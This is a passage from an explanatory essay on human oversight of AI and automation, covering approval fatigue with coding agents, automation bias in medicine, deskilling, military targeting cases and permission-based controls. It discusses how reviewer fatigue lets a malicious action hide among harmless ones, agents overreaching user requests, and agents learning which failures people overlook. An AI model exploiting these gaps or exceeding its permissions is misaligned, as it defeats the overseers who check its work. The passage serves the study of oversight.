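Anthropic also reports that users of the agent approve 97 per cent of permission requests but reject 39 per cent of the plans it submits for approval. The first figure means little by itself, since a perfectly careful person would approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. The second is more informative, although a user may reject a plan because they want a different design and not because they have spotted a danger. Even so, people who approve nearly every command evidently do read and object when the agent asks about the work as a whole.

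Many users had already stopped answering permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31 reports, the request didn't give the user enough information to make a decision. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains, and even an attentive user can't tell from the request what that code will do.

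Less scrutiny can also be a sensible choice. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* adjusted how carefully they checked according to the stakes, the time they had and their confidence in the AI, although some noticed only afterwards that they had stopped checking. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which studied how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of what users want. A tool that uses these approvals to learn when to stop asking for permission could therefore stop because users were tired, even if they still wanted to be asked.

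People can do far better than Anthropic's testers. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve or reject every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the ones that overreached.

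There were only 18 requests, all in plain language. Unrequested actions were also common, and Wolfe's results suggest that people search better when there is often something to find. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these mattered most.

Asking people fewer questions did not help them stop unrequested actions in Yan's experiment. Another group first set rules that told the assistant to allow, ask about or never take certain kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and received about 11 approval requests instead of 18. They approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40 per cent in the group that decided everything. This is partly because the "never" rules blocked some actions before anyone was asked. But even when Yan counted those automatic blocks, the group with rules stopped only about 40 per cent of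 the unrequested actions. Perhaps setting rules made people feel protected already.

### When asking more often lowers safety

If people do tire of requests, a system that asks about everything may be less safe than one that asks selectively. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models an automatic guard that scores the risk of each action, allows the low-scoring ones and sends the rest to a person. The person's chance of catching a dangerous action depends on ℓ, the number of reviews they have done so far:

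r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. If C is 25, the person catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with each review, until it reaches 20 per cent at the 65th review and stays there.

Suppose an agent takes 125 actions, including 40 dangerous ones spread evenly through the session. A person who reviews all 125 catches 48 per cent of the dangerous ones on average, or about 19. If the guard first removes 45 harmless actions, the person reviews only 80 and catches about 26 of the 40. Asking less often is safer here because reviewing harmless requests was using up the person's attention.

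This works only if the guard can distinguish harmless actions from dangerous ones. If it removed 45 actions at random, asking the person about every action would be better, because about 14 dangerous actions would run without review and the person would catch about 17 of the rest.

Turan's simulation used 125 hand-labelled actions and a guard based on a real language model. With C at 25, the safest setting sent 64 per cent of the actions to the person and let through 42 per cent of the dangerous ones, compared with 57 per cent when every action was sent. An attacker could exploit the same fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. When the guard sent the person 88 per cent of routine actions, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40 per cent chance of success.

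Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, so the simulation can't show that people tire this way. Anthropic's experiment gives some support to the downward slope but suggests that the curve starts much too high. Turan's most exhausted reviewer catches 20 per cent of dangerous actions, which is more than Anthropic's testers caught when they were fresh. Cutting the number of requests would do little for people who, from the start, approve them without reading.

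Reviewers of AI-written code become more lenient over longer periods. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents had proposed to public software projects in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the second half. Comments per review fell by 22 per cent from the first tenth of reviews to the last. The changes did not get smaller, and reviewers became less likely to approve human-written code in the same projects.

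Yu and colleagues think habit is the best explanation. But they had no measure of code quality, and companies updated their agents during the year. If the code improved, a good reviewer would also approve more of it and comment less. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) analysed about 10,000 comments by the same reviewers and found that they did not become less specific or less varied. That counts somewhat against the idea that reviewers were approving code without much thought, although the analysis could not cover approvals made without comment.

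### Accepting the machine's judgement

A permission request leaves the judgement to the user, but many medical systems suggest an answer that the doctor can accept or overrule. This creates a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. The habit is easy to acquire because accepting a suggestion saves effort and, with a good system, usually gives the right answer.

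In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms on the standard scale doctors use to decide whether a patient needs further tests. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting ratings, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

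When the suggestion was correct, all groups rated about 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were right only 19.8 per cent of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8 per cent and very experienced ones 45.5 per cent. Nobody rated the images without a suggestion, so part of the gap may exist because correct suggestions helped. The radiologists also knew that no patient depended on their answers. Even so, the experiment shows that expertise gives only partial protection against wrong suggestions.

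A machine can also mislead people by failing to mark something. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a small eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening specialists read 60 examinations with and without AI. The specialists' median detection rate for cancers that the AI missed was 71 per cent without the AI and 39 per cent with it. They looked at those cancers less often and for less time when they used the AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. They apparently took the absence of a mark to mean that they could move on.

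These experiments deliberately included many AI errors, so they exaggerate the overall harm. In ordinary screening the AI is usually right, so people who use it can do better. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening or to screening with AI support. Doctors found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.0 without it, and the AI cut their reading workload by 44 per cent. Cancers that appeared between screenings, a sign that doctors had missed something, were no more common with the AI.

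Doctors do not always defer to a machine either. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader reviewed a first opinion from either an AI or a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI rather than a person. But the AI raised more false alarms, so final accuracy was lower with the AI as first reader (80.8 per cent) than with a person (85.0 per cent).

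### A heart-sound classifier that gets worse

Overseers also need to notice when a system that used to work has stopped working. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 48 doctors and final-year medical students. Each classified 40 heart sound recordings as normal or abnormal, with advice from what they believed was an AI. The researchers told them the system had been 96 per cent accurate in earlier tests. In fact, they had scripted the advice to be right 90 per cent of the time in the first ten recordings, then 60, 50 and 0 per cent.

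The participants' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. By the end the system was wrong every time, but only 12.5 per cent of participants mentioned afterwards that it had become less reliable. The figure rose to 37.5 per cent when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, so most had not noticed the decline.

Half the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the advice, and could then change their answer. Designers often recommend this because it should make people think for themselves, but it did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, the group that decided first was right 52 per cent of the time after seeing the advice, little better than a coin toss, while the group that saw the advice first was right 65 per cent of the time.

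The group that decided first made more mistakes over the four blocks because they abandoned correct answers when the machine disagreed. Their initial answers did not get significantly worse. Their confidence in their own answers also fell sooner than their trust in the system. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96 per cent led people to doubt themselves instead of the machine.

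The trial is limited because 18 of the 48 participants were students and a classifier in a hospital would rarely fail so quickly or so completely. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording as an extra clue that something was wrong, and this may have confused participants. The mismatch probably isn't the main reason for the low score, because the participants who decided first had the same material and their first answers were more accurate.

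Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight: the person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. In the first block, participants scored 81 per cent with an AI that was right 90 per cent of the time, so their corrections made the result worse and they missed the first standard. In the later blocks, they did better than the failing AI but worse than people working without it, so they missed the second.

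Doctors can also gain little from a system that outperforms them. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. The median score was 76 per cent for those who could use GPT-4 and 74 per cent for the others. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. Sánchez suggests that AI helps more with mammograms because a doctor can quickly inspect the area it marks, while checking a full diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. The trial did not test this explanation.

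### Skills without practice

To overrule a machine, people have to know how to do the work themselves. Bainbridge pointed out that physical skills fade without use. An experienced operator who changes the temperature of a process brings it smoothly to the new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. After years of watching a controller, an experienced operator may have become a beginner again. Operators also usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than normal.

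Knowledge fades in a similar way, and people acquire much of it only by doing the job. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of 1983 depended on monitoring by people who had once run the process by hand, and that their successors would never have had that experience. At one automated plant, managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual. Bainbridge took this as a sign of how much skill matters to people, since it assures them they can take over if they have to.

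The best-known evidence on AI and skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced an AI that marks possible adenomas on the screen. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and in 22.4 per cent in the three months afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

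Sánchez treats this as an early signal, because the study did not randomly assign doctors or patients. The patients examined without the AI may have differed between the two periods. Three months also seems a short time for doctors who had each done at least 2,000 colonoscopies to lose a skill. According to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, the researchers suggested that doctors may become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without the AI. If so, some of the lost performance might return quickly once doctors stopped expecting the AI to help.

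The AI can still help patients while it is switched on. In a randomised trial that Sánchez cites, doctors found adenomas in 54.8 per cent of patients when they used such a system and 40.4 per cent when they did not. But a doctor overseeing the AI needs unaided skill to notice what it has missed.

Beginners may never acquire the skill. In an experiment described in Scientific American, researchers at Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task and let half of them use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the engineers with the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The difference was especially large on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a reviewer needs most. One short task can't show what happens over a career, but the result fits Bainbridge's worry about the second generation of monitors.

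Mitchell and colleagues combine these effects into the claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that people who supervise AI agents hand over so much of the thinking that they lose the judgement and expertise the job requires. The claim is plausible, but it covers several processes, each supported by different evidence. For example, a tired reviewer may recover after a break, while a doctor who has lost a skill needs practice. Much of the evidence they cite is also about people who use AI to do their work, not people who mainly supervise it.

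Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns a document for someone to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that someone must authorise, which requires following a plan as it unfolds. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. The rising approval rates that Yu and colleagues found could be adaptation, if the reviewers had good reason to trust the code more.

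### What helps the overseer

Warning people about automation bias doesn't make them immune to it. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received deliberately wrong suggestions from a language model still reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered ones. The course may have reduced the harm, but the trial included no untrained doctors for comparison. Long experience gave the radiologists some protection, which a short course can't provide.

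Bainbridge proposed that operators keep in practice by controlling the process by hand for a short time in each shift or, if that was impractical, by training on a simulator. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge also recommended practising general ways of diagnosing faults. The most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, Bainbridge noted, because their operators get so little experience on the job. For AI, Mitchell and colleagues similarly propose that people regularly do the underlying task without assistance. Neither proposal was presented with trial results, and Yuichi Mori, a co-author of the colonoscopy study, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

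Mitchell and colleagues also recommend breaks and rotation between tasks. Given Mackworth's results, breaks are a reasonable response to long watches, but they can only restore the attention that people had at the start. With their attention restored to that level, Anthropic's testers would have blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands instead of 5.

Another proposal is to plant known errors in a system's output and see whether reviewers catch them. This measures how well the review works and should also help reviewers find real errors by making errors less rare. Bainbridge warned against artificially making a computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. Organisations can reduce this loss of trust by telling reviewers that some errors are tests and revealing which ones after each review.

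There is better evidence for designing the task well than for telling people to be careful. Endsley and Kiris found that people kept more situation awareness when they kept more control over the decisions. In the Swedish screening trial, doctors had a narrow task and could quickly check the areas the AI had marked. Users of Anthropic's agent pushed back on plans far more often than on single commands, which suggests that an agent should ask about meaningful units of work. Mitchell and colleagues likewise recommend letting an agent finish a group of related changes before a person reviews them together. No experiment cited here shows that people catch more dangerous actions this way, and grouped review is suitable only when a person can still undo the changes.

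Some failures cannot be detected by any individual reviewer, however attentive. Sánchez describes a sepsis warning system that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. In a later test, it missed two thirds of cases, and 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Doctors who saw one patient at a time had no good way to discover how often it failed. Schlicker and colleagues therefore want hospitals and developers to track how well such systems perform across many patients.

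### Old effects and a possible new one

Most of the effects that supervising AI has on people had already appeared with simpler machines. Scientific American mentions accountants who had used an ordinary automated system for more than a decade and could no longer do several routine tasks when it was taken away. People may also defer to a machine much as they defer to a human expert. In one experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert.

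One developer using an AI agent may now answer more requests in an afternoon than a plant operator received in weeks, and an AI that reads images or writes code can weaken skills that earlier automation did not affect. If these effects grow large enough, they can also change the nature of oversight. A developer who starts to approve commands unread because the agent has usually been right no longer relies on their own check, perhaps without anyone having decided to make that change.

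Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop that is the strongest candidate for a new effect. Developers often train AI systems on people's ratings, and may treat a user's approval as a sign of success. If tired users approve confident summaries and simplified plans without checking them, training can reward the system for producing more of them. Users then have even less reason to look closely. An agent could also learn which failures people tend to overlook, even if no developer intended it.

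Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a risk but have not measured it in a working product. Developers could prevent it by comparing approvals with independent checks of the work before using them in training. If it did happen, it would be a real change from the control room of 1983, where an operator who stopped paying attention could miss a fault but the control system did not learn from the lapse.

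## Military targeting: speed, volume and classification together

Unlike a wrongly blocked payment, a military strike can't be reversed, so people have to check a target before the weapon reaches it. Speed, volume and classification can all make that check difficult at once. People may have only a minute to decide, or hundreds of targets to check in a day, and often no specification settles whether a dot on a radar screen or a man on a rooftop is an enemy. Air defence crews faced parts of this problem long before modern AI.

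### The Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's combat system, Aegis, automatically tracked many aircraft at once by radar and displayed them to the crew, but the crew had to identify the type of each aircraft themselves.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) puts the time from first detection to the decision to fire at seven minutes and five seconds. Captain Rogers was in the middle of a gun battle with Iranian small boats when he learned of a possible threat, about four minutes before he decided to fire. Once the aircraft came within ten miles, he had less than a minute.

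By then the crew had made two mistakes. Early on, an operator picked up an identification code that Iranian F-14 fighters used but the airliner was not sending. The operator had aimed the equipment at the airfield, and it didn't track moving aircraft automatically, so the code may have come from a military plane on the ground. Later, another crew member repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, while his display showed it climbing. The officer advising Rogers passed these reports on without checking his own console, which also showed the correct altitude. The large screens Rogers used could not show altitude in real time.

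General George Crist, who reviewed the investigation, thought the crew member had been so sure of an attack that he misread the evidence to fit it. He also thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that any one fact would have settled the matter in so little time, and he judged the captain's decision reasonable. But he agreed that the displays needed work. Aegis had collected accurate data, but the people who made the decision did not use it.

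### Patriot, 2003

Fifteen years later, American crews made the opposite mistake. The Patriot missile system shoots down aircraft and missiles, and its computer classifies the objects its radar detects. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was coming in to land, killing both men aboard.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains how this happened. The computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars) heading straight for the battery. Its criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those that Iraq might have. The battery also signalled the Tornado to identify itself but got no reply, probably because the aircraft's identification equipment had lost power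 without any warning in the cockpit.

The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but if it had been a real missile, waiting could have killed them. The army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. They had little other information because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew were in the loop because they fired the battery's missile themselves, but almost all their evidence came from the machine they were supposed to oversee.

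Less than two weeks later, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operation was "largely automatic", a design suited to heavy missile attacks. But in Iraq, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged only nine enemy missiles.

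This is the same base-rate problem as with the bank's fraud alarms. Patriot shot down only two friendly aircraft, about one for every 20,000 sorties. But because there were so few enemy missiles, those two aircraft accounted for 18 per cent of the 11 engagements by American units. Patriot also engaged all nine missiles, and none of them caused damage or deaths.

In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, traces the shootdowns to decisions that others had made years earlier. Hawley found that a series of operational tests had revealed the misclassification problem, but developers never fully fixed it and trainers didn't teach crews about it. Designers had automated what they could and left the operators with the rest, much as Bainbridge described. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot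 missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army also admitted that, after 12 years of training mainly against ballistic missiles, officers had lost some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything in the air.

The *Vincennes* crew should have looked at their system's data, while the Patriot crew should have doubted their system's classification, so a general instruction to trust automation more, or less, would have helped in one case and done harm in the other. Both crews needed a second source of information they could check within a minute, such as an altitude reading on the captain's screen or a working link to other radars.

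### How Maven produces targets

Aegis and Patriot respond to incoming threats, whereas the Maven Smart System, which Palantir makes for the US military, helps people find targets. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by applying AI to drone video. Analysts could not keep up with the footage, and watching it exhausted them. Stanley (2026) told a US House committee that Maven's engineers wanted software to alert analysts when an object of interest appeared.

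The system now takes in data from drones, satellites, radar and written reports. Image-recognition programs mark objects such as vehicles and people. Other software combines what different sources show about the same object or place, then ranks possible targets and recommends them to staff. A person approves or rejects the strike. According to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Maven drew on hundreds of intelligence sources in the 2026 war with Iran, and Anthropic's language model Claude added a further layer of reasoning.

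Maven therefore gathers and analyses much of the information and makes some of the choices. The officer who approves a strike still examines a single case beforehand, as earlier officers did. But the evidence has changed, because the officer may know the target only through Maven's summary.

Offensive systems also put a different kind of pressure on reviewers, because software that searches for targets can keep producing them for as long as it has data, whereas an air defence crew never has more real targets than the enemy sends. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes an effort to generate options faster. If the software proposes targets faster than staff can examine them, commanders must either leave some unused or have each one examined less thoroughly.

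### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

The United States began Operation Epic Fury, its campaign against Iran, on 28 February 2026. It struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to a Pentagon briefing reported in New Kerala's *US Reveals Epic Fury*. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, reported a total of more than 11,000 targets by 28 March in its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), and more than 13,000 by 6 April, the campaign's 38th day, in a later edition.

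Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the operation, said that with AI tools, work that once took hours or days took seconds. According to DefenseScoop, he also said that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

These totals combine targets that allow very different amounts of time. LatestLY reported that General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said more than 4,000 of the 13,000 were dynamic targets, which emerged during the fighting. A missile launcher that has just left its shelter may be gone in ten minutes, so the crew cannot choose how long its intervention window lasts. The other 9,000 or so presumably included many buildings and bases that staff could have studied for months before the war. The pace of the strikes is a poor guide to how long anyone spent deciding to hit those.

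Commanders have reasons to hit some fixed targets quickly. An air defence site that survives the first night can shoot at aircraft on the second. This urgency applies much more to a radar than to an office building, and an attacker who chooses when to start can also postpone strikes on targets that need more checking.

### How much staff time each target gets

A simple calculation gives the average amount of work that people could have put into each target:

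staff time per target = (people × hours each works) / number of targets

The main unknown is the number of people. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that in exercises an Army corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. The table uses these two numbers and one in between. It assumes each person works 12 hours a day and all the work on a target happens during the campaign. The last column assumes the staff work only on dynamic targets.

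| Staff | First day (1,000 targets) | 38-day average (13,000 targets) | Dynamic targets only (4,000 in 38 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 minutes | 42 minutes | 2.3 hours |
| 200 | 2.4 hours | 7 hours | 23 hours |
| 2,000 | 24 hours | 70 hours | 228 hours |

The results range from minutes to days, so the number of strikes alone can't show that review was a formality. The real figure for the first day could be much higher than the table suggests if staff had prepared most targets in advance.

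But these figures cover all the work on a target, including finding it, choosing a weapon and estimating the risk to people nearby. If a tenth of the 14 minutes goes to checking that the target is what it seems to be, that check lasts less than a minute and a half. Averages also don't show how the time is distributed. If one senior officer must approve all 1,000 strikes in a day, that officer has 86 seconds for each, even without sleeping, no matter how many people work under them.

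To find out how thorough the review was, an investigator would need to know when each target entered the system, when each reviewer opened the file and when they decided. The investigator would also need to know whether reviewers looked at anything besides the system's summary, how old the newest image was, how many targets the reviewers rejected, and what was really at the site. The *Vincennes* investigators had much of this information because the ship's data tapes let them reconstruct events to the second. Software that sends targets to people for approval could easily record most of it.

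### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The best-known figures on review times come from Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender that had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said that early in the war, reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man.

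The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people soldiers could attack, and that military rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

The six officers were anonymous, and their accounts can't establish how long reviews usually took across the army. The military's reply describes what analysts were required to do, which may differ from what they did. A required independent examination could still last only 20 seconds in a busy week. Records of when analysts opened and approved each file would help establish how long reviews took.

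If the officers' account is right, the check could catch only cases where the system had marked a woman by mistake. It would not catch the error if the system had marked a man who had the same name as a militant or had been given a militant's old phone.

The officers also said that the army had checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets before approving wider use of the system, and had found about 90 per cent of them correct. This was system-level oversight, and it produced a usable estimate of the error rate. At 10 per cent, about 3,700 of 37,000 people would be on the list by mistake. More sampling would have made the estimate more precise. But if commanders knew the error rate and went ahead, the main failure was their decision to accept it, rather than speed or the reviewers' lack of attention.

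### Minab, Barisha and Somalia

On the first day of the Iran war, a Tomahawk cruise missile struck an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. At least 168 people died, more than 100 of them children under 12, according to UN and Iranian officials cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Using satellite images, Amnesty International found that the building had been inside the base until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016.

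Anyone who relied on a target file made before the wall was built would have taken the school for part of the base. Outdated data is therefore a plausible explanation, but satellite images can't show which file the planners used, whether Maven recommended the site, or whether any AI was involved. The strike was part of a campaign that used AI heavily, which is a good reason to investigate a connection but does not establish one.

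If an old file was the cause, a human planner could have made the same mistake without a computer. AI could still have contributed indirectly, if there were too many targets for anyone to have time to look at a recent photograph. It could also have helped prevent the mistake, since software that compares old and new images might have detected the wall.

A different kind of error may have occurred in the Syrian village of Barisha in 2019, during the American raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, describes how Maven detected a vehicle that the military's human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said they were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim.

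If Barakat's account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and a person wrongly judged it to be a threat. But without the alert, the commander might never have known the vehicle was there. A more sensitive detector gives people more objects to judge, and so more chances to judge wrongly.

Shabibi also looked at what happened in Somalia after the US military introduced Maven there in December 2017. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Airwars recorded 64 alleged American strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before, and 153 alleged strikes and at least 79 civilian deaths in the two years after.

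Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the added strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect a rise in deaths per strike, from 0.39 to 0.52. The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians also rose, from about one in seven to more than one in five.

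Maven may have had little to do with the rise in strikes and in deaths per strike. Shortly before it arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened a rule that had required near certainty that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let less senior officers approve strikes. Either change could have caused both increases. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders cannot compare those with the rest.

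The figures are more useful against the claim that AI made the strikes safer, because they show no sign of it, but they don't rule it out, since deaths might have risen even more without Maven. Maven's early software was crude. Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* reports that the first models detected objects in unfamiliar terrain with less than 30 per cent accuracy, and sometimes less than 10 per cent, though it is not clear that this applied to Somalia.

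### Approval of each strike, or proof beforehand

In a position paper first published in 2019, the International Committee of the Red Cross argues that people must keep effective control and judgement over decisions that put lives at risk. It adds that this may mean designing AI systems to inform decisions at human speed instead of accelerating them to machine speed. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics raised a similar concern at a hearing in Washington in September 2026. On this view, a person who approves a strike without time to check it adds only a signature. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but sets no minimum time for it.

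Some military leaders think AI gives people more to base their judgement on. Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his staff had left a lot of information unused because they had too few analysts. An officer who sees ten relevant reports in a minute may well decide better than one who spends an hour looking for two of them. Faster analysis can also protect people without anyone deciding to attack. An Air Force general cited in the Washington Institute's article said AI had cut the time for threat warnings to reach a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to a few seconds.

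The argument depends on what commanders do with the time they save. If Maven halves the work on each target, the same staff can spend the saved time checking each one or attack twice as many. Patricia Brennan, an Air Force officer, sees great advantages in the faster pace in her Washington Institute article, but she also wants analysts who know when to question the machine. Analysts can do that only if commanders give them some of the saved time.

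Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy fighter pilot, questions whether human approval protects civilians. In a 2019 article, she argued for "meaningful human certification" of autonomous weapons instead of "meaningful human control". People who are tired, frightened or short of information often misidentify targets, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did. Cummings would have people decide beforehand what a weapon may attack, and she would require rigorous tests to prove that it identifies those targets better than people do.

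This argument is strong when testers can find out the right answer. They can fly aircraft and missiles past a Patriot radar thousands of times and count its mistakes, because they know what each one was. They can't do the same for a system that classifies people as militants, because a test may measure only how often it agrees with intelligence officers, who can be wrong.

The tests must also match the conditions of use. Patriot's designers had prepared it for heavy missile attacks, but the army used it in a war where many friendly aircraft were flying. Someone must also act on the results. Patriot's testers found the misclassification problem before the war, and the army used the system anyway. Experts have warned that the Pentagon lacks the staff and facilities to verify fast-changing AI systems independently, according to a summary by the Royal Australian Air Force.

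Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, has described a goal similar to Cummings's. According to the Washington Examiner's *Head of US Special Operations Command wary of AI use in military* (2026), he accepts that AI could determine what to hit, but only if people can be confident that it will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered".

However, certifying a weapon would not have prevented a strike based on an old file. A Tomahawk that lands exactly where its planners aimed has passed its test, even if the building there is now a school. To prevent such a strike, someone would have to look at a recent photograph of the building, and there is usually time to do so for a fixed target.

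## Ways of overseeing without examining every case

An engineer who runs a team of AI agents can't read everything they write. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, studied staff at the company that makes the Claude models. By August, the agents employees directed worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, highlights the study's estimates of how long people would need to read a week of their own agents' output at 250 words a minute. Marketing staff would need 12 hours and finance staff 43, while engineers and researchers would need 424, which is more than the 168 hours in a week.

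Much of that output is presumably routine or abandoned work that nobody needs to read, but even a tenth of it would fill an engineer's working week. People who can't review every case can still restrict a system before it acts, arrange for something to stop it while it acts, or check and correct its work afterwards.

### Permissions, tests and plans

The simplest way to control a system is to withhold access. An agent that can't reach the customer database can't delete it, however badly it misunderstands its task. Somebody decides beforehand which files, tools and accounts the agent may use, and nobody has to examine individual actions to enforce that decision. Reid and colleagues point out that organisations already treat their staff this way. They give each role only the permissions it needs and ensure that nobody can both start and approve a consequential action, such as a large payment.

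A limit can also apply to the format of a request. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes an accurate summary to a booking agent, which assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had to fill in a form with fields for the departure airport and cabin class, empty fields would make the booking agent stop and ask. The form wouldn't catch an incorrect airport if the chatbot entered one.

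Permissions often fail because people make them too broad to avoid the interruptions that narrow ones cause. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of the people who ran its coding agent from the command line had written their own rule to let some commands run without asking permission. Many of these rules covered every program in a particular language, which lets the agent do almost anything. The company's automatic mode now ignores such broad rules.

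People can test a system on cases with known answers to get some idea of what it will do with its permissions, then decide what rate of failure they can accept. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* shows how hard it can be to find good cases. To test the classifier that allows or blocks its coding agent's actions, the company had 52 real examples of actions that went beyond what the user wanted. The classifier allowed 17 per cent of them, or about nine. With so few examples, the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent.

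Anthropic also created 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside the company, and the classifier missed 5.7 per cent of them. Artificial cases give a more precise figure, but only for dangers the testers have already thought of. Real failures are better evidence of what goes wrong in practice, but someone has to notice and record each one, and they become rarer as the system improves.

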